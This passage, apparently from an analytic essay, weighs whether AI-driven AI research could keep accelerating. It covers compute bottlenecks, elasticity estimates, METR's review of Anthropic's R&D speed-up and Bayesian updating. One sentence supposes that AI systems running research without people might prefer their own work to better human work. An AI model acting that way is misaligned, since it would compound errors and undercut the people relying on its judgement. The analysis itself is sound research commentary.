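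If σ is below 1, ρ is negative and the scarcer input limits the total. If labour grows without limit while compute stays at 1, the labour term approaches zero, because a huge number raised to a negative power is almost zero. *E* then approaches α^(1/ρ). With α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4 (an elasticity of about 0.7), this is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7, so unlimited AI labour would make research less than six times as fast.

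The table gives the speed of research compared with today for several elasticities, with compute fixed, equal weights and no duplicated effort.

| Research labour | σ = 0.71 (ρ = −0.4) | σ = 0.83 (ρ = −0.2) | σ = 1 (ρ = 0) | σ = 2.58 (ρ = 0.61) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 | 330 |
| 1 million times | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 | about 320,000 |
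| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | no limit | no limit |

At an elasticity of 1, research speed has no ceiling, but a tenfold increase in labour raises it only about threefold. Above 1, abundant labour can make up for the missing experiments, and research speed eventually rises in proportion to labour.

Even with research effort at its ceiling, growth would soon slow because ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and effort is stuck at 5.7, growth returns to its old rate once software is 5.7 times as efficient. The elasticity of 0.7 comes from a study of US manufacturing by Oberfield and Raval. Researchers at Epoch AI used it to argue that a software-only explosion would fizzle out before efficiency rose tenfold. Tom Davidson disputes this in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

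The ceiling depends on compute's weight, α, as well as on the elasticity. If α is two-thirds instead of a half, the ceiling drops from 5.7 to 2.8 at ρ = −0.4, and from 32 to 7.6 at ρ = −0.2. A company could raise the ceiling by moving chips from running AI researchers to running experiments, but not by much. If experiments already used half of its chips, moving the rest would at most double the ceiling.

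### When an explosion is still possible

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when a software intelligence explosion can happen if AI can fully replace human researchers and compute is fixed. In the notation used here, the conditions are:

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | *r* > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | (1 − α) × *r* > 1 |
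| Below 1 | β < 0, so ideas get easier to find |

If the elasticity is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed staff of human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

An elasticity of exactly 1 is also a demanding condition. With the two-thirds weight on compute used in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, *r* would have to exceed 3. The paper's estimates of *r* ran from about 0.96 to 1.89. Even if software efficiency were growing tenfold each year, the lowest estimate would rise only to about 2.

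### What four laboratories bought

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure the elasticity for AI research itself. They collected data on OpenAI (2016 to 2024), DeepMind (2014 to 2024), Anthropic (2022 to 2024) and the Chinese company DeepSeek (2023 to 2024), which gave them 27 yearly observations.

Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages. With an elasticity of 2.58, a company buys six times as much compute per researcher, so its spending on compute triples relative to wages. With an elasticity of 0.7, it buys only 1.6 times as much, so its spending on compute falls by about a fifth relative to wages. In general, when one input gets cheaper, its share of the budget grows if the company can easily use it in place of the other, and shrinks if the company needs both.

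At these four companies, wages took up a shrinking share of the combined spending on labour and research compute. Whitfill and Wu interpret this in two ways:

- **Counting compute.** Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies devoted more of their budgets to it. The estimated elasticity is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so labour can replace compute.
- **Counting large experiments.** Here the input is the number of experiments a company can run at nearly the size of its largest models, which is research compute divided by training compute. Because the models kept growing, the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. The companies devoted more of their budgets to something that was getting more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18.

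The estimated elasticity is negative, which is impossible in the model, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing unless the number of large experiments also rises.

The data are too weak to decide between these interpretations. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year in which experiments used 90% of research and development compute and final training runs only 10%. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the result if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows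 whether it did. The staff figures also include people who do no research, and some of the wage figures come from job advertisements.

The first estimate is less stable than its standard error suggests. When Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of compute, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the dividing line, if only by about one standard error. With equal weights, an estimate of 0.89 implies a ceiling of roughly 300-fold.

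Whitfill and Wu note that the version of the analysis that counts compute relies on better data. But if that version were correct, adjusting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer, and the adjustment reversed it. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

### Do the figures from manufacturing carry over?

Davidson's reply focuses on estimates from other industries, which put ρ between −1.2 and −0.15. With equal weights, these values imply ceilings between about 2 and 100. He argues that AI research is probably less constrained, and that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

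One of his reasons is that the studies typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. Most of the studies also measure short-run effects, and longer-run estimates tend to be higher, perhaps because companies need time to reorganize production around a newly abundant input. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI systems might reorganize research in days or weeks.

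These are good reasons to doubt that the ceiling is exactly six, but weaker reasons to expect a high ceiling, because nobody has tested an elasticity of 1 over such a range either.

Davidson also points out that the studies measure the effect of having more workers, while AIs doing research would also become smarter and faster. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median answer was six times. If that is right, differences in ability between people could account for a speed-up as large as the ceiling at ρ = −0.4. The survey is weak evidence, though, because it collected only eight opinions about a hypothetical company.

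More capable researchers could also get more out of each experiment. They might choose better ideas to test, stop unpromising runs early or learn the same thing from a smaller run. Few such options exist in a washing machine factory. After considering these possibilities and discussing them with AI researchers, Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. He admits that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. His preferred range for ρ also depends on giving labour and compute equal weight. With two-thirds of the weight on compute, ρ = −0.2 gives a ceiling of 7.6, which he would consider implausible.

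### Experiments that get cheaper

Davidson's most important objection is that researchers need experiments, and compute is only a means of running them. If better algorithms halve the compute each experiment uses, the same chips can run twice as many experiments.

Suppose each doubling of software efficiency doubles both the supply of AI labour and the number of experiments. Research effort then doubles too, whatever the elasticity. Effort therefore rises in proportion to *A*, as it did when research consisted only of thinking, and an explosion once again requires only that *r* exceed 1.

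Sceptics reply that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the company's biggest training runs. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for an experiment of a given quality, but they also let the company train a better model on its full supply of chips. Whitfill and Wu note that these two effects cancel out, so the number of large experiments the company can run stays the same.

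A company could avoid the shortage for a while by training models of the same capability on fewer and fewer chips. Its experiments would then need fewer chips too. The company would have a growing number of AI researchers of about the same ability, and would later have to decide when to use the chips it saved to train smarter ones.

Davidson also responds that researchers might learn to predict a large model's behavior from ever smaller experiments. He adds that over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can now run fewer experiments close to that size. If these experiments were essential, he argues, progress in algorithms should have slowed. But a company's progress depends on its own chips rather than the world's, and a company that expanded its total compute as fast as its training runs could have kept the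 number of large experiments steady.

Better software might also reduce the computing power that experiments need, but more slowly than it reduces the computing power that AI labour needs. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency doubles AI labour but allows only 1.4 times as many experiments. If the elasticity is below 1, the number of experiments eventually limits research effort, which then rises only with the square root of *A*. An explosion would then require an *r* above 2. The rate at which experiments come to need less computing power may therefore matter as much as the elasticity, and there is even less evidence about that rate.

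Davidson concludes that a shortage of compute is unlikely to block an intelligence explosion in its early stages but could well block it later. He says that ρ = −0.2 and ρ = 0 differ little as long as labour is no more than a thousand times today's level. This seems optimistic, since the table shows research becoming 10 times as fast with ρ = −0.2 and 32 times as fast with ρ = 0.

He gives a 10% to 40% chance that software progress equivalent to a 100,000-fold increase in training compute will happen within a year on fixed hardware. Anson Ho reasons differently and expects strong compute bottlenecks, but in his Epoch AI article he gives about a 15% chance of software progress of that size within a year, which falls within the same range.

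### Advances that pay off only at large scale

Compute could also limit progress after researchers have found a good idea, because some ideas are worth much more in large training runs. The transformer is the main example. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues found that the larger the training run, the more compute the transformer saves compared with an older type of neural network. They put the saving at about 77-fold for training runs of the size common in 2017.

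Other improvements, including later refinements to the transformer and a better method of adjusting the network during training, helped about equally at every scale but contributed little to the total. Ho explains that most of the measured gain came from the transformer itself and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, and that both improvements became more valuable as training runs grew.

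Cunningham and colleagues use a deliberately extreme example to show what this could mean for an intelligence explosion. Let *T* be training compute and *C* the capability of the resulting model. The usual assumption is that *C* = *A* × *T*, so better algorithms can always make up for a lack of compute. In the extreme case,

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

If *A* and *T* are both 10, capability is 100. A large number of AI researchers could raise *A* to 1,000 and capability would still be 100, because the training runs would be too small to benefit from their discoveries. If the company then doubled its training compute, *T*, to 20, capability would rise to 400, because the larger runs could use more of those discoveries.

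This possibility also weakens Davidson's argument based on the past decade. Progress may have continued despite a shortage of large experiments partly because researchers kept getting more out of existing ideas by using bigger training runs.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Of 36 improvements used to train Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, researchers could have developed half with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with only eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. But this count treats all improvements as equally valuable. It is also based on the compute needed to develop each one, which could be small even if the improvement helps only in a huge training run. And among the improvements that needed significant resources, the compute required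 has doubled every year.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) argues that some improvements help even at low levels of compute, and cites DeepSeek-V3 as a model that came close to the frontier despite hardware constraints. Ho writes that AI improved in the year before his February 2026 article without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explain this more easily than ideas that depend on scale do. If so, AI systems might keep making progress by building better training data and practice tasks, although the value of good data could also depend on scale. Reasoning training, for instance, would probably have done little for a model as small as GPT-2.

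Ho doubts that researchers could easily find ideas that bring large gains without larger training runs, since people would probably have found them already. But companies that expected more compute every year had little reason to look for them, so this objection is weaker than it seems.

### How to tell the cases apart

The most direct test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, then compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose this but note that it would be expensive. They suggest using AI agents instead of people, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

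The survey would be cheap, but asking about a doubling of labour wouldn't easily distinguish between the elasticities that matter. With equal weights, doubling labour speeds up research by 38% if the elasticity is 0.7, by 41% if it is 1 and by 47% if it is 2.58. No manager could estimate progress that precisely. The differences become obvious only when labour increases far more than compute. With 100 times as much labour, the speed-ups for the same three elasticities would be about 4-fold, 10-fold and 35-fold.

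AI agents make an increase of that size affordable, but a disappointing result could mean either that the agents lacked compute or that they duplicated each other's work. To find out which, the experimenters would have to vary compute as well. If the same agents made much faster progress with compute for more experiments, then compute was holding them back, and otherwise the problem was the agents.

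Ideas that depend on scale need a different test. Researchers could keep the size of training runs fixed and measure whether new algorithms keep improving results as quickly as before. Ho and Whitfill also propose checking how often algorithms that succeed in small runs succeed in large ones. The answer matters most at the scale of the largest models, where only a few organizations have enough chips to run the test.

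## What AI-assisted research inside the companies shows so far

AI companies already use AI throughout their own research, so their records can partly substitute for the experiments described above. They provide evidence on whether AI has already sped up progress and whether it could do the research without people. AI might double a laboratory's pace by assisting its researchers, but the loop would still depend on those researchers.

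### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most detailed outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff examined Anthropic's benchmark scores for unreleased models and its data on training compute, staffing and AI use. They also interviewed about 15 employees.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

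METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. If AI supplied 80% of the added speed, progress without it would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI multiplied that pace by about 1.6.

METR also looked for limits on algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, and saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck. But its view changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it was not confident in its final assessment.

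Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

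Outsiders can therefore examine the benchmark trend but have to trust METR on most of the rest. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. That makes wishful thinking a less likely explanation for the result. But METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

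Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's, though its public wording suggested a larger gap. In August the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the speed had doubled, as Benzinga (2026) reported. In the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup and called a higher figure plausible, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

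### How the index turns test scores into a trend

Anthropic's index is its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's method gives every model a single capability score and every benchmark a difficulty on the same scale. The expected result of a model on a benchmark is

$$\text{expected result} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply results improve with capability. Fitting these numbers across many models and benchmarks at once lets researchers compare models tested on different benchmarks, as long as the benchmarks overlap enough.

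Suppose *a* is 0.1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should get 50% of the marks. A model 10 points higher should get 73%, one 30 points higher 95%, and one 40 points higher 98%. A ten-point gain in capability is therefore easy to see in the middle of the range, but near the top it adds only three percentage points to the score, which a few faulty questions could hide. METR notes that models are nearing the top of more and more of Anthropic's benchmarks.

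A steady rise on this scale corresponds to roughly exponential growth in some other measures of ability. Naam describes a rule of thumb that each five-point gain on Epoch's index goes with a doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. According to *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the recent trend in METR's graph is about 29 points a year, so the earlier trend must have been about 15. If the rule of thumb also applied to Anthropic's index, the time horizon would now be growing more than fiftyfold a year, compared with about eightfold before.

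Such a calculation may greatly overstate what the models can do in practice. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR warned the acceleration might apply only to tasks that a program or a language model can grade. This is plausible, because developers can train a model directly on such tasks. METR also says the calculation could err in the other direction, since growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

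### Did AI cause the change in the trend?

The size of the acceleration depends on which models the analysis includes and what shape it assumes for the trend.

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate, including unreleased models | 1.9 |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
| A one-off jump at Claude Mythos, followed by a steeper trend | 1.63 |
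| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's range across its alternative choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |

METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model because of the unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR offers two possible reasons why the figure for all developers is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

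The figure of 1.63 comes from dprkay's alternative reading of the same graph, in which part of the rise was a one-time jump caused by the release of Claude Mythos, a larger type of model. Todd had earlier suggested, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that Anthropic might have brought future gains forward by training an unusually large model. METR's finding on training compute is evidence against this explaining the whole acceleration. Even dprkay's reading requires a steeper trend after the jump than before it.

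The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a more serious rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but showed one of about the same size in late 2025. On this account, Anthropic benefited from reasoning training a year later than OpenAI, and AI-assisted research may have contributed little to the speedup.

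The industry data fit the first part of this story. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. AI agents were then too weak to have nearly doubled the pace by helping with research, so a change this large can happen without a feedback loop.

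Naam cites an analysis by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. This doesn't directly contradict METR, which ruled out only training compute as an explanation, because a company could also have spent more on staff, data and experiments.

Nostalgebraist's account explains the timing and size of the change well, and METR accepts that other causes mattered in late 2025. But a delayed benefit from reasoning training should produce one increase followed by a steady trend, and METR saw signs that some of Anthropic's growth rates had recently risen again. Progress at OpenAI would be the clearest test. The company already had its increase from reasoning models in 2024, so a second increase without faster growth in compute would be much harder to explain unless AI-assisted research caused it.

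### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's employees merged eight times as much code per person per day into its software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of the merged code, according to Tom's Hardware. Claude also succeeded at 76% of the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up some training code. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

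Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. The training-code test is closer to AI research, but a computer can grade it by timing the program. A 52-fold gain on a test program also doesn't mean the company can train its models 52 times as fast, since engineers have presumably already made the real training code much more efficient.

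In a July note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa tried to work out how much more research each person does if code output rises eightfold. In one standard economic model, a researcher who used to spend a share *s* of working time on coding becomes 8^*s* times as productive. For half the time, this gives

$$8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$$

Kwa concludes that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output under every model he considered, and AI might also have helped with other work. However, he assumes that each line of code is as useful and concise as before. If the new code were only half as useful per line, the effective rise in code would be fourfold instead of eightfold, and output would exactly double by the same formula. If researchers had spent only a quarter of their time coding, the eightfold rise would have multiplied output by about 1.7.

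### Asking the staff

Employees report much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, those using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. This was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

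There is good reason to doubt such estimates. In an early-2025 trial by METR, software developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them faster. AI has improved a lot since then, but the trial still shows that people can misjudge whether AI is speeding them up or slowing them down.

The productivity gain from AI has become harder to measure because developers no longer like to work without it. In a February update on a later study, METR (2026) found that the study was missing the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most, and probably also the most active users, so its estimate of the gain was likely too low. Self-reports are probably too high, so the true gain may lie between the two, though that range is wide.

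Surveys can also make AI look less useful than it is. In February 2026 Anthropic relied on a staff survey to argue that its models posed very little risk from automated research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and found that the survey provided little evidence either way. It criticized the small sample, the wording and the coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence from outside the survey. It added that AI could speed up research substantially long before it could do all of the work.

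"Four times as productive" can mean several things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a strict interpretation, in which the company would find its AI exactly as valuable as having no AI but staff who did everything four times as fast, including meetings, thinking and writing. The article considers a fourfold gain in this sense very unlikely. An engineer who finishes four times as many coding tasks could sincerely report a fourfold gain even if the company's research sped up much less.

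In an August METR note, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush also looked for an acceleration in results instead of effort, using public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Discoveries are closer than lines of code to what would sustain the feedback loop. But they vary greatly in importance, and a rise in mathematical discoveries wouldn't necessarily mean that AI research had sped up.

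### Work that no program can grade

Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly as an assistant. They said it could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, but they saw early signs that this might soon change.

Data from real work at other companies suggest why people remain involved. Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure for unclear or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Predictions of these task lengths based on benchmark scores were 41 times too long for Google and 33 times for OpenAI.

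An assistant with an 80% success rate can still save a lot of time if someone checks each result. But suppose a project has ten such steps, all of which must succeed, and nobody corrects the mistakes. The project's chance of success is then 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Real projects may go better because agents can check their work and try again, provided they can recognize a bad result.

A research loop without people would depend on AI systems' ability to choose which results to build on. If the systems settled for a first attempt, or preferred their own work to better work by people, errors could carry over from one round to the next.

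The "shadow evaluations" of 2026 tested AI agents on ordinary scientific research. The agents worked on questions from papers that had not yet appeared, so they could not look up the answers. The papers' authors rejected the results. Authors may judge an unfamiliar approach to their own question harshly, but peer reviewers and colleagues make similar judgements about most research.

METR reported in March 2026 that the people who maintain software projects would have rejected about half of the code changes that recent AI agents had written and that had passed automatic tests. Newer models may do better. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

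These results suggest that AI is weaker at work that needs an expert's judgement, not that it lacks research ability in general. It has solved famous open problems in mathematics, where a computer can check every step of a proof. Nobody knows how much of AI research needs expert judgement, and developers may be able to turn some of that research into work that a program can grade.

### What a twofold speed-up implies for later rounds

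METR's assessment is evidence that automation has some effect on the overall pace of progress. But "continue" as defined here requires the growth rate to rise over many rounds, and it has clearly risen only once. A single increase is weak evidence of how strong the loop is. If AI multiplies the pace by 1.6 and the pace then stays there, the calculation described earlier gives a loop strength of about 0.38, far below the threshold of 1. But with a loop strength above 1, the pace would also pass through 1.6 times its original level as it kept rising.

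More depends on how much additional research labour it took to get the speed-up. Suppose the pace rises as a fixed power of research labour while the other inputs grow as before. Three estimates of the productivity gain then have very different implications:

| Gain in research labour behind the 1.6-fold speed-up | Effect on the pace of a further tenfold gain |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4.8 times as fast |
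| 4-fold | 2.2 times as fast |
| 12-fold | 1.5 times as fast |

The twofold gain is the top of the range in METR's survey of technical workers, the fourfold gain comes from the earlier Anthropic survey, and the twelvefold gain from the Slack polls. The highest reports from employees imply the weakest feedback, because if people really became 12 times as productive and progress became only 1.6 times as fast, something else must be limiting research, such as compute for experiments. If they became only twice as productive, labour still has a large effect. None of the figures in the table account for ideas getting harder to find.

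A large gain from AI assistance could also stop growing. People still have to do whatever AI can't, as in the earlier example of AI doing 95% of the tasks, so later gains depend on the tasks that AI currently does worst. Progress could then stall if those tasks remain hard to automate, or suddenly accelerate if one new training method makes AI good at many of them.

METR's finding about bottlenecks doesn't settle which of these possibilities is right. It concerned limits that would prevent further progress, and even without such limits, progress could continue at twice the old pace for a year without speeding up again. METR did infer a significant risk of faster acceleration, because it saw no strong diminishing returns. But its evidence comes from a company whose compute supply was still growing, so it can't show whether better software could sustain the acceleration on a fixed stock of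 chips.

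## How confident anyone can be

Even complete records from inside Anthropic would leave much of the question open. They would cover a few rounds of improvement, while the outcome depends on the returns to research in rounds that nobody has reached.

### What a short record can show

Ord gives a mathematical version of this limit. Whether capability would reach infinity by a definite date depends on the total time that all future gains would take, and therefore on the returns at every level of capability. Today's returns could later fall or become much higher, so measurements over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out a runaway process unless one assumes a formula for the returns and trusts it far outside the measured range.

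Take the earlier example of growth at 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. In the usual economic models, growth that accelerates always ends in infinity. But if the growth rate simply keeps gaining ten percentage points a month, capability follows

$$A(t) = A_0\, e^{0.05t^2}$$

with *t* in months. This accelerates for ever and is still finite at every date. Three monthly figures can't show which path a system is on.

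"Continue" here doesn't require infinite growth, but short records are also a poor guide to whether acceleration will last. A ceiling can be undetectable until capability is close to it. On a standard S-curve, growth has slowed by 1% when capability reaches 1% of the ceiling, and by 10% when it reaches 10%. If researchers can measure growth rates only to within 10%, they will see no sign of the ceiling until capability is a little over three doublings away from it.

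Ord still counts short-run returns as limited evidence. If a 1% rise in capability goes with more than a 1% rise in the speed of progress, that somewhat favours an explosion. He would also look at whether this ratio is rising or falling, and at how quickly and how far the generation time can shrink. He suggests requiring companies to report their generation times.

### One record, two scales

The choice of scale causes a separate problem. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a program whose rating climbs steadily is improving linearly in points but exponentially in its odds of beating a given opponent. Ord sees no agreed way to decide which kind of scale is natural for AI.

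This problem affects the definition of "continue". In the example above, the growth rate of *A* rises every month. If we measure the same system by the logarithm of *A*, which grows as 0.05*t*², the growth rate is 2/*t*, or 20% a month in month 10 and 10% a month in month 20. The same process therefore continues when measured by *A* and stalls when measured by its logarithm.

Ord points out that a quantity that grows to infinity still does so after this change of scale, because its logarithm also reaches infinity. But an infinite value can itself be an artefact of the measure chosen. Engineers often measure reliability by the average time between failures. A machine that stops making mistakes scores infinity on that measure, but 100% if the measure is the share of tasks completed correctly. Similarly, an infinite time horizon on METR's measure would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of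 task in the test, which is far short of unlimited intelligence.

A partial remedy is to measure progress in calendar time, by asking how many years of progress at the old pace now happen in one year. The answer is the same whether progress is measured on a linear or a logarithmic scale. But this method requires estimating how long the newest gains would have taken at the old pace, which nobody can observe.

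### Which history to compare it with

With so little direct evidence, people turn to comparable cases, and much then depends on which cases they choose (the reference class).

Most technologies improve quickly, meet diminishing returns and level off. This is a good reason to expect any single AI method to do the same. It is weaker evidence that the whole process of AI improving AI research will level off, because better AI software increases the supply of research labour, whereas a technology such as a drug doesn't produce more researchers to improve it. Researchers can also move to a new method when an old one stops improving, so a field can keep advancing after each of its technologies has levelled off.

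The history of the world economy, by contrast, supports the claim that a feedback loop of this kind can accelerate through many doublings even if ideas get harder to find. The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that population and economic growth had sped up greatly over the past million years, with the growth rate roughly proportional to the number of people alive. Under that rule, each doubling of population takes half as long as the one before. More people had more ideas, which improved technology and made it possible to feed still more people.

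But this loop stopped accelerating once families chose to have fewer children, a limit that may not apply to AI workers. A more serious difference is that the human loop also used more land, energy and tools as it grew, while a software intelligence explosion would have to run on a fixed stock of chips. The figures for prehistoric populations are also rough, and human history is a single case.

Neither comparison fits well enough to be the sole basis for a probability. Someone who estimated 10% from the record of technologies and 60% from the record of the world economy, and gave them equal weight, would start at 35%. That figure depends mostly on the choice of comparison.

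### Who has to prove what

Thorstad puts the burden of proof on those who expect an explosion, because growth rarely accelerates for long. Chan and colleagues argue that there is a coherent pathway to one that is "consistent with the existing evidence". That is enough to support their conclusion that the possibility deserves serious attention, but not to show that an explosion is likely, since a stall is also consistent with that evidence.

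People who expect an explosion sometimes say there is no known reason for progress to stop. The strength of this argument depends on how likely anyone would be to find such a reason if it existed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that some bottleneck will end the acceleration, and investigators look for one and find nothing. If they had a 90% chance of spotting a real bottleneck, the probability that one exists falls to 9%. If they had only a 30% chance, it falls to 41%.

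METR's search at Anthropic is probably closer to the second case, because it looked only a year ahead and Anthropic's supply of compute was still growing.

A stronger reason to expect an intelligence explosion to continue would combine a mechanism that produces acceleration with measurements showing that the mechanism is strong enough and isn't weakening. The mechanism exists, since software can supply labour for its own research, but measurements of its strength fall on both sides of the threshold for sustained acceleration.

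Sceptics also need positive reasons for expecting a stall. Every growth process eventually meets an obstacle, but we can't infer from this whether the obstacle will arrive after one doubling or twenty. Still, one bottleneck that holds in any round is enough to stall the acceleration, so predicting that it will continue is a stronger claim than predicting that it will stall. If each round had an independent 90% chance of keeping the acceleration going, the chance of it lasting ten rounds would be about 35%. The real rounds aren't independent, because high returns in one make high returns in the next more likely, so with the same 90% chance per round, the chance would be higher than 35%. Even so, the acceleration is less likely to last ten rounds than to last one.

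### How far a speed-up should shift belief

Bayes' rule makes it possible to say how much a piece of evidence should change a credence, meaning a degree of belief expressed as a probability. For evidence *e*,

$$\frac{P(\text{continue}\mid e)}{P(\text{stall}\mid e)}=\frac{P(\text{continue})}{P(\text{stall})}\times\frac{P(e\mid \text{continue})}{P(e\mid \text{stall})}$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, compares how probable the evidence is under each view, and a ratio near 1 barely changes belief.

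People who expect the explosion to continue and people who expect it to stall both predict that AI will speed up research at first. Suppose an early speed-up has a 90% chance of appearing if the explosion would continue and a 75% chance if it would stall. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, so someone who thought continuation was 50% likely should move to about 55% after seeing the speed-up. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed is evidence of this kind.

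A test that holds compute fixed would separate the views better. Suppose a company froze its stock of chips and its human staff, and the growth rate of its software still rose in each of three successive rounds. This might have a 60% chance of happening if the explosion would continue and a 10% chance if it would stall, for a likelihood ratio of 6. The probabilities are invented, but they show how different the two kinds of evidence are:

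| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Starting at 20% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An early speed-up | 1.2 | 23% | 55% | 83% |
| Growth rate rises for three rounds on fixed compute | 6 | 60% | 86% | 96% |
| Growth rate fails to do so | 0.44 | 10% | 31% | 64% |

A large burst that ended later would also pass this test, so a good result would be strong evidence against an early stall but much weaker evidence about how long the acceleration would last.

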